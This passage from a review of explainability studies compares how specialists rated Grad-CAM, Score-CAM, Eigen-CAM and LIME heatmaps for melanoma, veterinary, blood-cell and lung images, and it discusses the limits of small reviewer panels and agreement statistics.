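Dermatologists reached a different verdict on both Eigen-CAM and Score-CAM. *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* (Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues, 2023) used 100 images that a network had correctly classified as melanoma. Two dermatologists, both co-authors, graded each lesion from 0 to 2 for asymmetry, irregular borders and variation in colour. They then graded the heatmaps on corresponding scales without knowing which method had produced them.

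The grades for lesion and heatmap matched completely in 40.0% of comparisons for Grad-CAM and 30.2% for Score-CAM. They were at opposite ends of the scale in 6.4% of comparisons for Grad-CAM and 15.4% for Score-CAM, the worst result of the five methods. In order of preference, one dermatologist ranked Grad-CAM first and Grad-CAM++ second, the other reversed that order, and both ranked Score-CAM third. One found that Score-CAM marked specific areas but missed much of the lesion, while the other thought the areas it marked were not always relevant.

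Matching grades can be a coincidence. LIME, which divides the image into patches and estimates the importance of each, had the highest rate of complete matches for asymmetry, at 57.5%. Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues point out that its patchy heatmaps are almost always asymmetrical, as are most melanomas. The preference ranking is also weakened by the fact that the dermatologists saw the names of the methods when they ranked them.

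The dermatologists ranked Eigen-CAM fourth and fifth, complaining that it often placed a rectangle over the whole lesion. The veterinarians may have liked it better because their task was different. Dusza and colleagues note that rough shading over the heart is often enough for a condition such as an enlarged heart. A dermatologist, by contrast, already knows where the lesion is and wants to see which parts of it look malignant.

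### What a small panel can show

A panel of two or three specialists can identify obvious failures, such as a rectangle that covers everything, and explain what would make a heatmap useful in their work. It cannot reliably rank methods whose ratings differ by a few tenths of a point. Showing the panel more images reduces the effect of unusual images, but the result still depends on the same few people's tastes. The panel that preferred Ablation-CAM to Grad-CAM was larger than any of these, but its ten members were lay people.

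The veterinarians often disagreed. Dusza and colleagues measured how similarly the veterinarians ranked the heatmaps, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The results ranged from 0.12 to 0.38, and Score-CAM was among the methods on which the veterinarians agreed most.

Measures of agreement between reviewers become unreliable with very few cases. In *LungCraft*, two reviewers judged six Grad-CAM heatmaps of lung tumours. Both approved five, and they disagreed about the sixth. The paper reports a kappa of 0.45, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But these counts give a kappa of 0, because one reviewer approved all six heatmaps and would have agreed with the other just as often by chance. The paper describes the review as exploratory and does not claim clinical validity.

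Other recent studies with specialists have also tested only Grad-CAM, so they cannot help in choosing between it and Score-CAM, but they do show how much specialists' ratings depend on what they are asked. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, three specialists in blood diseases each rated 50 different heatmaps. Their ratings averaged 4.3 out of 5 for whether the heatmap focused on the relevant parts of the cell, but 3.6 for whether it gave enough information for a diagnosis.

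Measuring whether heatmaps improve diagnoses requires a different experiment. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without heatmaps and then with heatmaps from Grad-CAM. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. They had already seen the images by the second reading, so familiarity may explain part of the improvement. Varying the order could separate the effect of the heatmaps from that of familiarity, and giving some radiologists Score-CAM's heatmaps instead could allow a direct comparison of the two methods.
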